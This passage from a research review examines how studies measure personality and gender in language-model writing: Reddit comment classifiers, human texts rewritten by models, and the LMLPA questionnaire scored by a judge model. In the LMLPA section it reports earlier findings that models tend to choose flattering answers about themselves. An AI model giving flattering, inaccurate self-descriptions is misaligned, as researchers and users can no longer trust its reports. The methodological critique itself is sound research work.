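Here the x's are the numbers in the embedding, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. The invented text about the party from the background section has the embedding (3, 4, 0). If the weights for extraversion are 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1 and b is −0.3, the sum is 1.5 − 0.8 + 0 − 0.3 = 0.4, and the score is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.4) = 0.60. Training finds the weights that best separate high-extraversion examples from low-extraversion ones. Each of the five traits has its own set of weights.

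The weights therefore depend entirely on the examples. *On the Interplay between Musical Preferences and Personality* (Shem-Tov and Rabinovich, 2025), which introduced the classifier, reports that GPT-3.5 wrote them, although Sotto Porat and Rabinovich describe the training data as Reddit discussions. Shem-Tov and Rabinovich gave GPT-3.5 the definition of a trait and asked for paragraphs by people with a high or a low level of it, which produced between 272 and 453 short passages per trait. The passages are deliberately exaggerated. The writer of one extraverted example "absolutely" thrives in social settings and wants to be counted in for any party. Shem-Tov and Rabinovich used Reddit data only after training, when they applied the classifiers to about 576,000 texts by fans of different kinds of music.

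A high agreeableness score means that a comment resembles GPT-3.5's portrayal of an agreeable person. Shem-Tov and Rabinovich also tested the classifiers on passages by another model, Google's Gemini, and accuracy ranged from 87.4% for openness to 99.1% for neuroticism. But Gemini was given the same kind of prompt, so the test mainly shows that the two models portray the traits similarly.

A more informative check used human raters, who judged 250 real Reddit texts as high or low on a trait and agreed with the classifiers on 86.2% of them. This is good evidence that the classifiers match readers' impressions, at least when the choice is between high and low. It is not evidence about the Reddit writers' own personalities, and Koutsoumpis and colleagues found that the words linked to outsiders' ratings mostly differ from those linked to self-ratings.

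Shem-Tov and Rabinovich used generated text because questionnaire labels had worked badly. Three existing tools were right only 50% to 57% of the time on student essays labelled with the students' own questionnaire results, where guessing gives 50%. When the researchers added Facebook posts labelled in the same way to their own training data, accuracy on the Gemini passages fell from 87.4% to 52.6% for openness and from 99.1% to 73.1% for neuroticism. They blame the labels, since the same questionnaire score is applied to everything a person writes. The drop may also have occurred because people who call themselves open don't write like the text GPT-3.5 produces to represent an open person.

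Reddit comments may carry little information about self-rated traits. Hedrih (2026), in *The link between dark personality traits and online toxicity*, describes a study in which people with stronger dark traits reported more uncivil behaviour online. However, these traits were not linked to toxicity in their actual Reddit comments, or to any of the linguistic features the study measured.

### Trait scores for people, Claude and Llama

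The table gives the average scores, with standard deviations in brackets, for people and two of the six models. The last two columns show the differences from people as Cohen's d.

| Trait | People | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 3.3 | d, Claude | d, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.425 (0.061) | 0.440 (0.066) | 0.476 (0.071) | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.315 (0.057) | 0.340 (0.063) | 0.401 (0.083) | 0.42 | 1.17 |
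| Extraversion | 0.491 (0.079) | 0.490 (0.086) | 0.491 (0.087) | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Agreeableness | 0.309 (0.066) | 0.330 (0.070) | 0.416 (0.087) | 0.31 | 1.36 |
| Neuroticism | 0.512 (0.080) | 0.518 (0.088) | 0.450 (0.088) | 0.07 | −0.73 |

Llama's agreeableness stands out most. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random Llama comment scores higher than a random human one 83 times in 100, compared with 59 times for Claude, which is close to the 50 expected by chance. The other models fall in between, with effect sizes (d) of 0.64 for GPT-4.1, 0.95 for GPT-4.1 mini, 1.18 for Mixtral and 1.26 for Qwen.

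Sotto Porat and Rabinovich conclude that all the models score higher than people on agreeableness and lower on neuroticism. The agreeableness claim is correct. The neuroticism claim holds for five models, with d ranging from −0.22 for GPT-4.1 to −0.80 for Mixtral, but Claude scored slightly above the human average. With some 10,000 comments on each side, Claude's difference is statistically significant, but d is only 0.07, so its neuroticism score was about the same as the human one.

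The scores are usable only for comparison, because a classifier trained on exaggerated passages won't necessarily put ordinary writing in the middle of its scale. A score of 0.5 is supposed to separate low from high, but the human average for agreeableness is 0.309, nearly three standard deviations lower. Taken literally, the scores would make about 998 in 1,000 human comments disagreeable, along with five in six of Llama's.

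The rise in agreeableness may not be specific to that trait either. People have the lowest average scores on openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness, followed in order by Claude, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. Llama has the highest on all three, and only Mixtral and Qwen, which fall between GPT-4.1 mini and Llama, swap places from one trait to another. Three separate traits would be unlikely to produce such similar rankings. A single feature of the prose, such as polish or a positive tone, could raise all three scores. Sotto Porat and Rabinovich decline to interpret conscientiousness because it is hard to infer from text, but its scores are so similar in pattern to those for agreeableness that the same caution should probably apply to both.

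They attribute the agreeableness to training, since developers train models to be cooperative, and they point to replies that open with phrases like "I'm so glad you shared this". That is plausible, but the study has no comparison that could confirm it. A direct test would compare a finished model with its base model, the version before developers train it to follow instructions and hold conversations. *Do AI Assistants Reinforce Investor Beliefs?* (Balasubramaniam, Sabat and Ray, 2026) also compared model and human replies to the same Reddit posts, which were about investing, and found the model more optimistic about the market. To look for the cause, the paper included a base model with the same architecture and initial training text.

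Language models may have written some of the 11,678 comments treated as human. Some of the comments date from 2025, since they discuss that year's release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, and *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) documents machine-generated text in 51 subreddits between 2022 and 2024. Any such text in the sample would make people and models look more alike than they are.

### Validation by subreddit

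Reddit users are anonymous, so Sotto Porat and Rabinovich could not give them a questionnaire or look up their gender. Instead, the researchers ranked the subreddits by average score and checked whether the top and bottom of each list made sense. Human comments scored highest on neuroticism in forums about obsessive-compulsive disorder, post-traumatic stress, bipolar disorder, attention deficit disorder and new parenthood. They scored lowest on extraversion in forums including those about books, poetry, journaling and meditation. The researchers take this as a sign that the classifier captures the traits reliably.

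The classifier could have produced these rankings by detecting either neurotic authors or distressing subjects. A calm nurse who explains symptoms in the post-traumatic stress forum has to use words such as "trauma" and "panic". Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing authors with known traits within one forum, or following the same authors across forums.

In one of the paper's examples, a person, Llama and Claude each replied to a post about memory loss and chronic post-traumatic stress. The human reply scored 0.677 for neuroticism, Llama's 0.650 and Claude's 0.714, all far above the average for their group. The post's subject is the obvious reason for the two models' high scores.

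Han and colleagues call such classifier scores "context-free" because the classifier is given the text but not the situation it was written in. They therefore added a judge model that was also given a description of the task. On Reddit, a judge model given the original post might adjust for a sad subject, though it would have its own biases.

Topic is much less of a problem when comparing people with models, because both replied to the same posts, so it can't easily explain why Llama scored 1.36 standard deviations above people on agreeableness. Most of that gap must come from the way Llama writes, whether or not the classifier is really measuring agreeableness.

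### The gender classifier

The study's second classifier estimates author-style gender by giving each comment a score from 0 to 1 for the likelihood that a woman wrote it. Sotto Porat and Rabinovich tried several classifiers and kept the one whose results looked most reasonable to them, Srivastav's *Gender-Classification*. It is a retrained version of DistilBERT, a small language model from before ChatGPT. It dates from around early 2023 and is available on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models.

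Outsiders can't tell what data the classifier was trained on, because the description on Hugging Face's *Gender-Classification* page consists only of the words "unknown dataset" and "More information needed". According to the training log, each pass through the data took 4,390 steps of 16 texts, so the training set had about 70,000 texts.

The log also lists 100% accuracy on the test data, reached after the first pass. This is a warning sign, because no method should be perfect on ordinary short comments, and Schwartz and colleagues reached 91.9% with at least 1,000 words from each person. Perfect accuracy suggests that the answer was obvious from the texts, or that the same texts appeared in both the training and test data. For example, a classifier could learn a list of first names labelled by gender almost perfectly without learning anything about how women and men write. This is only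 a guess, but the published information doesn't rule it out.

The table gives the results at temperature 0. The last column is the share of comments that scored above 0.5, which the researchers count as female.

| Writer | Average score | Standard deviation | Counted as female |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.591 | 0.300 | 65.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.535 | 0.282 | 56.7% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.553 | 0.242 | 62.1% |
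| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.580 | 0.260 | 66.7% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.600 | 0.264 | 70.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.602 | 0.256 | 70.0% |
| Mixtral | 0.639 | 0.251 | 74.1% |

Some models score above the human average and others below it, but the differences are small, from d = −0.19 for Claude to 0.17 for Mixtral. Sotto Porat and Rabinovich conclude that gendered language in the models' comments is broadly similar to that in people's comments but varies somewhat less.

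In the human row, the classifier labels almost two thirds of the comments as female, which is surprising because Shem-Tov and Rabinovich note that Reddit's users tend to be young and male. Women may have written a larger share of the comments in the selected forums than on Reddit as a whole, or the classifier may lean towards "female" on this kind of text. It is impossible to tell which without knowing the commenters' gender.

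The researchers also compared gender scores by subreddit. Comments by people scored highest on average in forums about baby names, toddlers, motherhood, anime and parenting, and comments by the models scored highest in forums such as knitting, sewing and cooking. Forums about politics, football and stocks scored low. Some of these forums probably have more female or more male members, but a classifier that only recognised words like "toddler" and "shares" would produce the same list. The check is also partly circular if the researchers had chosen this classifier because its results fitted their expectations. Comments by fathers in the parenting forum would be a better test, because if they scored as high as the mothers' comments, the classifier would be measuring the subject of the comments rather than the writer's gender.

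If topic does drive the gender scores, the main result is almost inevitable. People and models replied to the same posts, so a classifier that measured only topic would give them similar averages. Those averages would not show whether a model's style is closer to women's or to men's.

### An anime comment scored 0.999

The paper's most puzzling example is a human comment on a Japanese cartoon series about a boy with 100 girlfriends. The commenter says the series "should not work" but has become even funnier and more sincere in its second season, and praises its jokes and "genuine heart". The classifier gave a 0.999 likelihood that the author was female.

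Nothing in the printed excerpt shows that the writer is a woman. Sotto Porat and Rabinovich list anime among the forums whose high scores fit intuition, but an enthusiastic review of a comedy about girlfriends could easily come from a man. The word "girlfriends" or the emotional praise may have raised the score.

Topic alone cannot explain the scores. Claude's reply to the same post also names the series, and it scored 0.550, while Qwen's scored 0.673. Claude's comment opens with "Dude" and dwells on a zombie parody and a fight-cartoon reference. It is impossible to tell from the score whether the classifier is also responding to a female style, a few emotional words or an accident of its unknown training data. A score of 0.999 would mean near certainty only if someone had shown that about 999 in 1,000 comments with such scores come from women.

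A comment about DeepSeek and the stock market and Mixtral's reply to the same post both got the opposite result, 0.001. GPT-4.1's reply scored 0.107. The three texts have similar subjects and a similar explanatory tone, so we also can't tell from them whether the classifier responded to topic or style.

The models' scores vary less than people's, with standard deviations between 0.24 and 0.28, compared with 0.30 for people. Sotto Porat and Rabinovich connect this to an earlier finding that automated social media accounts vary little in apparent gender and age. But the difference could also arise because a classifier gives fewer extreme scores when it is less certain, and text by language models may contain fewer of the cues this classifier relies on.

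### Default output or a role?

By the definition used here, the comments in Sotto Porat and Rabinovich's study are not default output. The researchers wanted to observe the models in their most "natural" setting and assigned no personality, but "several social media users" is still a role, and the models invented personal details to play it. In reply to the post about memory loss, Claude claimed to have "the same thing" and Llama mentioned a car accident a few years earlier. GPT-4.1 told another poster that its family had stopped buying gifts for adults.

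The researchers acknowledge among their limitations that the instruction "may itself bias stylistic patterns" and so confound what the classifiers infer about personality and gender. They leave it to future work to separate the effects of the prompt from the model's own tendencies.

Each model invented a group of commenters for every post, and its score is the average over that group. A model that followed the instruction well would write some rude comments and some anxious ones, because real threads contain both. The study may therefore rank the models by how well they imitate Reddit commenters. Claude's closeness to people may reflect skill at this imitation, as in "Holy shit, yes!", and Llama's agreeableness may mean that it slipped back into the manner of a helpful assistant.

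Trait scores vary slightly more among the models' comments than among people's. Sotto Porat and Rabinovich suggest that the models' training data contains a wider range of personalities than Reddit does. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked for diverse comments.

Leaving out the role would create a different problem, because a model that receives only the post will probably answer as an assistant, with advice and perhaps a numbered list. Few people on Reddit write like that, so the comparison would be between two genres.

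*Experiences Build Characters* (2026) proposes that personality classifiers score frequent commands as extraversion and an impersonal style as low agreeableness. If these hypotheses are right, an assistant's list of instructions would look extraverted because of its format alone.

No prompt is neutral, but researchers could measure how much the choice of prompt affects the scores by sending the model the same posts with no instruction, with a request for one reply, with an instruction to reply as one Reddit user, and with an instruction to reply as several. Balasubramaniam and colleagues did a small version of this. When they told the model to respond as a professional investor, the gap in optimism between its replies and the human ones narrowed but did not close.

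Other work also suggests that giving a model a role only partly changes its style. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) reports that ChatGPT uses nouns heavily and that prompting only marginally reduces the differences from human writing. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025), classifiers recognised model-written social media replies with 70% to 80% accuracy. Optimising the models brought sentence length and word count closer to human levels, but differences in emotional tone persisted. A classifier for agreeableness or neuroticism is likely to pick up emotional tone, so some of the gap between Llama and people would probably remain under a different prompt.

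### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the Reddit study on models released in 2026, so it is unknown whether newer Claude models still write Reddit comments about as agreeable and as neurotic as people's. The closest recent work, *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026), tested Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 in October 2026. However, the models answered survey items on behalf of 200 personas per condition, and each answer was a single digit from 1 to 6, which left no prose for a classifier to score. Sotto Porat and Rabinovich have released their posts, comments and code, so repeating the Reddit study would need little more than access to the models.

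## Human texts rewritten by models: what survives of the author

Many people use language models to polish their own writing. To study this experimentally, researchers can take texts whose authors' traits or gender they know or can infer, have a model rewrite them, and score both versions with the same tool. The prompt contains the author's entire text, with its subject, length and much of its style, so the score of a rewrite reflects the author as well as the model.

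A simple equation separates the two influences:

rewritten score = a + b × original score

Here b is the share of the differences between authors that survives, and a is an amount the model adds to every text. Suppose words like "I" and "my" make up 4% of one essay and 12% of another, and 3% and 7% of their rewrites. Half the difference between the authors has survived, so b is 0.5, and a is 1. An essay with 2% would come out unchanged, and the model pulls all other essays towards that level.

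The design is well suited to finding such a pull, because each original is the control for its own rewrite. If texts by many different authors all shift the same way, the cause must be the model and its instructions. But the design cannot give a trait profile of the model's default output, because the model's scores depend on what the author wrote. In the example, the model scores 3% on one essay and 7% on the other.

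### Scientific abstracts before and after

Pervez and Titus (2024), in *Inclusivity in Large Language Models*, had Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mistral Large, all since replaced, rewrite 3,390 scientific abstracts. They prompted each model to "imagine yourself to be an author and researcher", then scored the originals and the rewrites with LIWC-22.

The table shows how closely the two versions correlated in some of the 33 categories with results.

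| Category | Claude | Gemini | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | .86 | .91 | .89 |
| Politics | .85 | .88 | .85 |
| Risk | .85 | .85 | .84 |
| Positive emotion | .48 | .56 | .54 |
| Certainty | .51 | .43 | .48 |
| Analytic style | .33 | .49 | .37 |
| Discrepancy ("should", "would") | .22 | .22 | .22 |

Pervez and Titus conclude that the models capture the psychological traits in the authors' texts. But many of the highest correlations are for words about the subject. A rewritten abstract about flood risk still has to mention risk. The correlations are much lower for certainty and analytic style, which depend more on how someone writes.

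A correlation also doesn't measure a, the amount added to every text. If a model had doubled the positive words in every abstract, the correlation would be 1. Pervez and Titus don't report average scores before and after rewriting, so we can't tell from their results whether the models shifted all the abstracts in one direction. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) finds such a shift in other scientific texts, where model paraphrases had longer and more complex words and fewer common words such as "the" and "of".

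### A t-statistic is not a ratio

For the gender comparison, Pervez and Titus used software that infers gender from names, which classed 418 abstracts as written only by women and 946 as written only by men. They left out the other 2,026, which had authors of both genders. They then used t-tests to compare the women's and men's abstracts, first in the originals and then in each model's rewrites.

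The t-statistic for length in the original abstracts was 5.86, with women's abstracts longer. The paper interprets this as a ratio, stating that women "use 5.86 times more words than male authors". It makes the same mistake elsewhere, for example in calling men about five times more polite. The conversion to Cohen's d gives a much smaller difference:

d = 5.86 × √(1/418 + 1/946) = 5.86 × 0.0587 ≈ 0.34

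If abstract lengths follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen abstract by women is longer than a randomly chosen one by men about 60% of the time. If the standard deviation were 80 words, the average difference would be 27 words.

Men's abstracts scored higher on politeness than women's, both in the originals (t = 5.70) and in Claude's rewrites (t = 3.70). These values convert to a d of 0.33 for the originals and 0.22 for the rewrites. The table gives the same conversion for other categories.

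| Category | Higher in abstracts by | Original | Claude | Gemini | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | women | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Insight ("think", "know") | women | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Politeness | men | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Positive emotion | men | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Achievement | women | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Curiosity | men | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

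Pervez and Titus conclude that the models magnify gender differences. That fits the last three rows, but the politeness gap shrank with every model. They also never test whether a gap differs between the originals and the rewrites, and only note where it is significant in one but not the other. For conflict words, the gap was not significant in the originals (t = 1.95) but was in Claude's rewrites (t = 2.53), although d barely changed, from 0.11 to 0.15.

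The published figures allow a rough version of the missing test. If r is the correlation between original and rewritten scores, then

t for the change ≈ (t after − t before) ÷ √(2 × (1 − r))

With Claude, the result is about 1.0 for conflict, 2.4 for politeness, 2.3 for positive emotion and 3.7 for curiosity. Across all three models, more than 20 of about 100 such results exceed 2, whereas about five would by chance. The models therefore probably narrowed some gender gaps and widened others.

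### Gender or field of research?

The prompt didn't mention the authors' gender, so any gap between the rewrites of women's and men's abstracts must come from the abstracts themselves. Field of research is an obvious possible cause. If the women in the sample more often worked in psychology or education and the men in engineering, women's abstracts would contain more words like "think" and "know" regardless of style. A model that kept each abstract's topic would reproduce that gap without responding to gender.

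Academic field could also explain why some gaps grew. A model might add more upbeat words to an engineering abstract than to one about illness, which would widen the gap in positive emotion. Pervez and Titus do not control for field, though they recommend studying disciplines separately in future work.

Field probably doesn't fully explain the gender differences in the originals. *Investigating individual writing style as a contributor to gender gaps in science* (2022) compared women's and men's papers, holding sub-field and year constant, and found larger differences in writing style in the social sciences and humanities than in the physical sciences. A sample that pools all fields therefore mixes differences in subject with differences in style, in proportions that depend on the fields it contains. Comparing women's and men's abstracts within one sub-field, before and after rewriting, would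 largely remove this problem.

### Predicting the author after rewriting

A more direct test is whether a classifier can still infer the author's traits from the rewrite. Sourati, Ozcan and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Keepers*, tested rewrites by GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 70B, using one prompt to rephrase the text and another to correct its syntax and grammar. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2026), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, expanded the study to twelve prompts and replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3 70B.

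The researchers studied personality in 2,348 stream-of-consciousness essays by students who had filled in the Big Five Inventory, and divided the students into high and low scorers on each trait. The essays came from the same collection that Jiang and colleagues compared with PersonaLLM's stories. The researchers studied gender in speeches by 710 members of the US Congress, with equal numbers of women and men and about 4,000 words per speaker.

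They trained several kinds of classifier on original texts only, some using word frequencies and others embeddings. Each classifier then predicted the traits of authors it had not seen, once from their original texts and once from the rewrites. They measured success with the F1 score. For women, this score combines the share of texts labelled "female" that women wrote with the share of women's texts that the classifier labelled "female". The same score is calculated for men, and the two are averaged. When the two groups are equally common, the average is usually close to the share of correct answers.

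The last column of the table shows how much of the original advantage over chance disappeared.

| Trait | Original | Rewritten | Chance | Advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | .694 | .623 | .495 | 36% |
| Personality | .658 | .602 | .514 | 39% |
| Political party | .664 | .591 | .490 | 42% |
| Empathy | .657 | .603 | .541 | 47% |
| Moral values | .640 | .578 | .521 | 52% |
| Age group | .351 | .260 | .244 | 85% |

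The average fall of about six points is large relative to the classifiers' small original lead over chance. They lost more than a third of that lead for gender and personality, and nearly all of it for age.

Both papers report these figures, even though they list different Llama models and different numbers of prompts. The later paper is therefore not an independent replication, but it describes the effect in much stronger terms. In 2024, Sourati and colleagues wrote that rewriting "slightly reduces" the predictive power of the texts, and found that it significantly reduced the performance of only 31% of the gender classifiers. The later paper calls the erosion of linguistic distinctiveness "alarming".

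All the drops are highly statistically significant, but the tests count each training run of a classifier as a separate observation. The 1,372 runs for gender reuse speeches by the same 710 people, so the tests don't show how well the result would hold for other authors.

Speeches in Congress are also an unusual sample of women's and men's writing. Staff draft many of them, and the source collection reaches back to the nineteenth century, when Congress had no women. The researchers balanced the sample by gender, party and age, but don't mention balancing it by period. If the women's speeches are more recent on average, a classifier could identify women partly by the modern subjects they discuss, which would remain after a model rewrote the speeches.

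### Word markers that stopped working

Sourati and colleagues also checked which links between LIWC categories and traits remained. The table gives some of the correlations for the essays when the models were asked to rephrase them.

| Trait and word category | Original | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness, long words | .09 | .00 | .04 | .04 |
| Agreeableness, swearing | −.12 | −.06 | −.03 | −.03 |
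| Conscientiousness, swearing | −.11 | −.07 | −.01 | −.03 |
| Neuroticism, "I" and "my" | .15 | .16 | −.02 | .15 |
| Neuroticism, negative emotion | .19 | .20 | .18 | .21 |
| Extraversion, positive emotion | .10 | .12 | .09 | .10 |

Long words stopped working as a marker of openness, probably because the models put them in everyone's text. The links with swearing became weaker but were still significant in the later paper. Negative emotion survived because it is part of what an anxious student has to say, so a faithful rewrite keeps it. The link between neuroticism and "I" disappeared only with Gemini. The paper's example of a rephrased essay drops "I guess" from a remark about the weather and everyone's mood.

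Social words were the gender marker that survived rewriting, with women using more of them than men (d = 0.36 before and 0.28 after). The difference in negative emotion words fell from 0.25 to 0.09 and was no longer significant. Anxiety words are classed as a lost marker in the 2024 paper but as a surviving one in the later paper.

Such lists of lost and surviving markers can exaggerate the changes because they depend on a significance threshold. Sourati and colleagues count the link between extraversion and pronouns as lost, although the correlation fell only from .064 to .055.

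### From female to male

After GPT-3.5 or Gemini Pro rewrote the texts, the classifiers switched from a correct "female" prediction to an incorrect "male" one more often than the reverse (d = 0.37). With Llama 2, they switched about equally often in both directions. The later paper describes the shift towards "male" as consistent across models, but it gives the same statistic, so the evidence is clearest for GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro.

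The classifiers also more often classified the authors as Democrats (d = 1.35) and as older people (1.09). They rated them as less extraverted (0.52), more agreeable (0.27) and more open (0.21).

Ordinary editing could produce much of this pattern, so it doesn't necessarily show that the model writes like an older, liberal man. Longer words are a marker of openness and swearing is a marker of low agreeableness, so a model that lengthens words and removes swearing will make authors look more open and more agreeable. Women use more pronouns and emotion words than men on average, so cutting these could make a text look more male. The gender classifier was also trained on speeches in Congress, so "male" here means similar to men's speeches there.

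### Lost signal or unfamiliar style?

A classifier trained on original texts can fail on rewrites either because the information about the author has disappeared or because it remains in a style the classifier wasn't trained on. Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, point out that Sourati and colleagues cannot distinguish these two cases, and that retraining the classifier on rewritten texts makes it possible to do so.

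Their own experiment measured signals in single messages, such as hostility and politeness, rather than lasting traits. They asked four small open models to polish messages that people had already rated. After polishing by Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between a classifier's toxicity scores and the human ratings fell from .83 to .35. Retraining the classifier on polished messages raised the correlation to .53, recovering 39% of the loss. For politeness, retraining recovered 54%. Most of the toxicity signal was gone from the text, since the model had deleted swearing from 82% of the messages that contained it. No one has reported the same test for gender or the Big Five, so some of the apparent loss in those traits may be recoverable.

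The amount of editing also affects how much of the original signal survives. Llama-3.1-8B changed 36% of the words and word fragments in a message and preserved 42% of the toxicity signal, while Alibaba's Qwen3-14B changed 10% and preserved 94%.

When a signal survives rewriting, it may come from the text's subject rather than the author's style. Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, tested whether software could tell which of a group of known authors had written a text after a small Qwen model had thoroughly rewritten it. Accuracy fell from 81.5% to 15% for 50 bloggers, but only from 71% to 70% for 25 journalists, because each journalist covered a particular subject that was still recognisable. When the software used only function words such as "the" and "of", accuracy fell substantially for the journalists too.

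The same explanation may partly account for the gender score of .623 after rewriting. Social words were among the markers that survived, and a speech about families will contain them whatever its style.

### Newer models and human editors

Any editor changes a text, so a fair test also needs revisions by people. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT. The students had received comments from an expert and revised their drafts. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model, then compared embeddings of the texts. The students' revisions were small and went in different directions, while the models' revisions were much larger and mostly went in the same direction, even when the prompt asked for minimal edits.

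van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, found a similar pull in the style of newer models. In March 2026, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote 300 personal stories. On average, all three moved all 13 measures of style in the same direction. Words became 8.5% longer, emotion words rose by 14%, and first-person pronouns fell by 9%. Contractions such as "can't" became much rarer in transcripts of speech but slightly more common in stories that were already formal, so the models pulled both kinds of text towards a middle level.

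Rewriting shifted the texts by an average of 0.60 standard deviations for GPT-5.4, 1.29 for Claude and 1.45 for Gemini. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the average shift by 32%, but reduced the loss of first-person pronouns by only about 10% to 15%.

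## Open answers scored by a judge model: the LMLPA test

Because a rewritten text always carries traces of its human author, researchers who want a trait profile of the model alone often give it a personality questionnaire. But the model's answers can depend on the layout of the form. In *LMLPA*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo rate itself on the 44 phrases of the Big Five Inventory, where 5 meant "very much like me" and 1 meant "not like me at all". They then reversed the scale and asked again. With the reversal accounted for, 16 of the 44 answers changed, even though the model ran at temperature 0.

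Two sets of answers agree partly by luck, especially if a model mostly gives 4s and 5s. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of answers that match, and p_e is the share that would match by chance. If 70% match and 40% would match by chance, kappa is (0.70 − 0.40) ÷ (1 − 0.40) = 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Zheng and colleagues used a weighted version, which treats a change from 4 to 5 as a smaller disagreement than a change from 1 to 5. The weighted kappa for the reversed questionnaire was 0.401, which is low for a trait that is supposed to be stable.

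Newer models have similar problems. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) asked models about the same behaviours both as statements to rate and as scenarios with four possible responses. The models' rankings in the two formats were unrelated, with an average correlation of −.07.

Even perfectly stable answers might not measure personality. Psychologists trust the Big Five Inventory because people's answers fit other evidence about them, such as how friends describe them, but researchers can't assume this for language models. An item like "can be moody" depends on having feelings, which Zheng and colleagues say a model cannot have. Contreras lists earlier findings that models tend to agree with statements whatever their content, tend to choose flattering answers, and don't reproduce the five-trait pattern found in people's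 answers. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) considers the possibility that a model could recognise which trait an item is about and answer all the items for that trait consistently, whether or not the answers were true.

### From questionnaire items to questions about language

Asking for text instead of a number avoids part of this problem, because there is no scale to reverse and the questions can be about writing instead of feelings. For LMLPA (Language Model Linguistic Personality Assessment), Zheng and colleagues rewrote all 44 phrases as open questions about how the model uses language. For example, the neuroticism item "I see myself as someone who is depressed, blue" became "To what extent do you generate text expressing sadness, hopelessness, or low energy?" They chose this wording because neuroticism is linked to negative emotion words.

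Four psychology researchers and a counsellor then reviewed the questions in separate interviews. They accepted most of the openness and extraversion questions but wanted larger changes to those on conscientiousness and agreeableness. For example, the item on having a forgiving nature had become a question about adapting to contradictory instructions, and one expert replaced it with a question about staying kind when a user is rude. All five found neuroticism difficult to adapt.

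Some of the final questions concern ability more than personality, such as whether the model misses important details or knows a lot about art. Another is about how far the model goes beyond its training data, which it has no obvious way to measure.

The answers are also only partly open. The prompt introduces a personality test and requires a one-sentence reply containing "always", "often", "sometimes", "rarely" or "never". These words correspond to the scores 5 to 1, so each answer contains something close to a multiple-choice response.

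### What the judge scored

GPT-4-Turbo was also the judge. It received each answer with the name of the trait and rated the respondent on a scale from 1 to 5, for example from "very conservative" to "very open". Three of the experts rated the same 44 answers, and the judge's scores correlated with theirs at .83 to .88. The correlations were .75 to .84 with Llama 3 8B as the judge and .70 to .81 with BART, an older and smaller model.

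These correlations are high, but the task was easy. One answer about responses on creative topics began "I often exhibit a limited range", which makes a low openness score almost automatic. Removing the frequency words before scoring would have shown how well the judge could score the answers without them. The correlations also pool all five traits, so they would be high if all the raters scored the neuroticism answers low and the others high, even if they disagreed about the answers within each trait.

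The judge model scored the answers without access to the writing they describe. If an answer described a limited range on creative topics, LMLPA would give the model a low openness score on that question, even if the model wrote inventive poems.

Zheng and colleagues ran three reversal tests with GPT-4-Turbo:

| What they reversed | Changed, out of 44 | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of the ordinary questionnaire | 16 answers | 0.401 |
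| Order of the frequency words in the open questions | 7 answers | 0.730 |
| Scale used by the judge | 6 scores | 0.877 |

The LMLPA paper contrasts the questionnaire's 0.401 with 0.877 to show that LMLPA is more stable, but 0.877 only measures how consistently the judge scores answers. The open questions' 0.730 is a fairer comparison because, like 0.401, it measures whether the model describes itself the same way twice. Even this comparison gives the open questions an advantage, since reversing the questionnaire's scale changed what each number meant, while "always" kept its meaning wherever it stood in the list. Open answers are probably more stable, but by less than the paper implies.

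The 0.730 also includes a sensible correction. In one case the model first answered "I never generate text that could be perceived as disrespectful" and then that it "always" tries to be respectful. Zheng and colleagues counted these as the same answer. They also compared embeddings of the answers before and after the reversal and found a median similarity above 0.96. This is weaker evidence because embeddings can miss opposite meanings, as Gjurković showed, so a change from "often" to "rarely" might barely lower the similarity.

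Llama 3's scores changed much more when its scale was reversed (kappa = 0.279), although it had agreed well with the experts in the original layout. A judge model can therefore agree with human experts and still depend on the wording of its instructions.

### Four components instead of five

To test reliability, Zheng and colleagues needed many different respondents, so they created 250 versions of GPT-4-Turbo by combining ten short life descriptions with 25 personality profiles, one for each of five levels of each trait. Cronbach's alpha ranged from .869 for extraversion to .936 for openness, higher than the averages for people who take the Big Five Inventory.

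The prompts probably account for much of this consistency. The most agreeable profile lists ten descriptions, such as "very warm, very kind, very cooperative". A model that follows it will give agreeable answers to all the agreeableness questions, which is enough to produce a high alpha.

Zheng and colleagues then used principal component analysis, which looks for groups of questions whose scores rise and fall together. They found only four components, though five distinct traits should produce about five. Agreeableness and extraversion each had their own component. Openness shared a component with some of the conscientiousness questions, and neuroticism shared one with other conscientiousness questions. The researchers dropped four questions that fitted poorly and kept 40.

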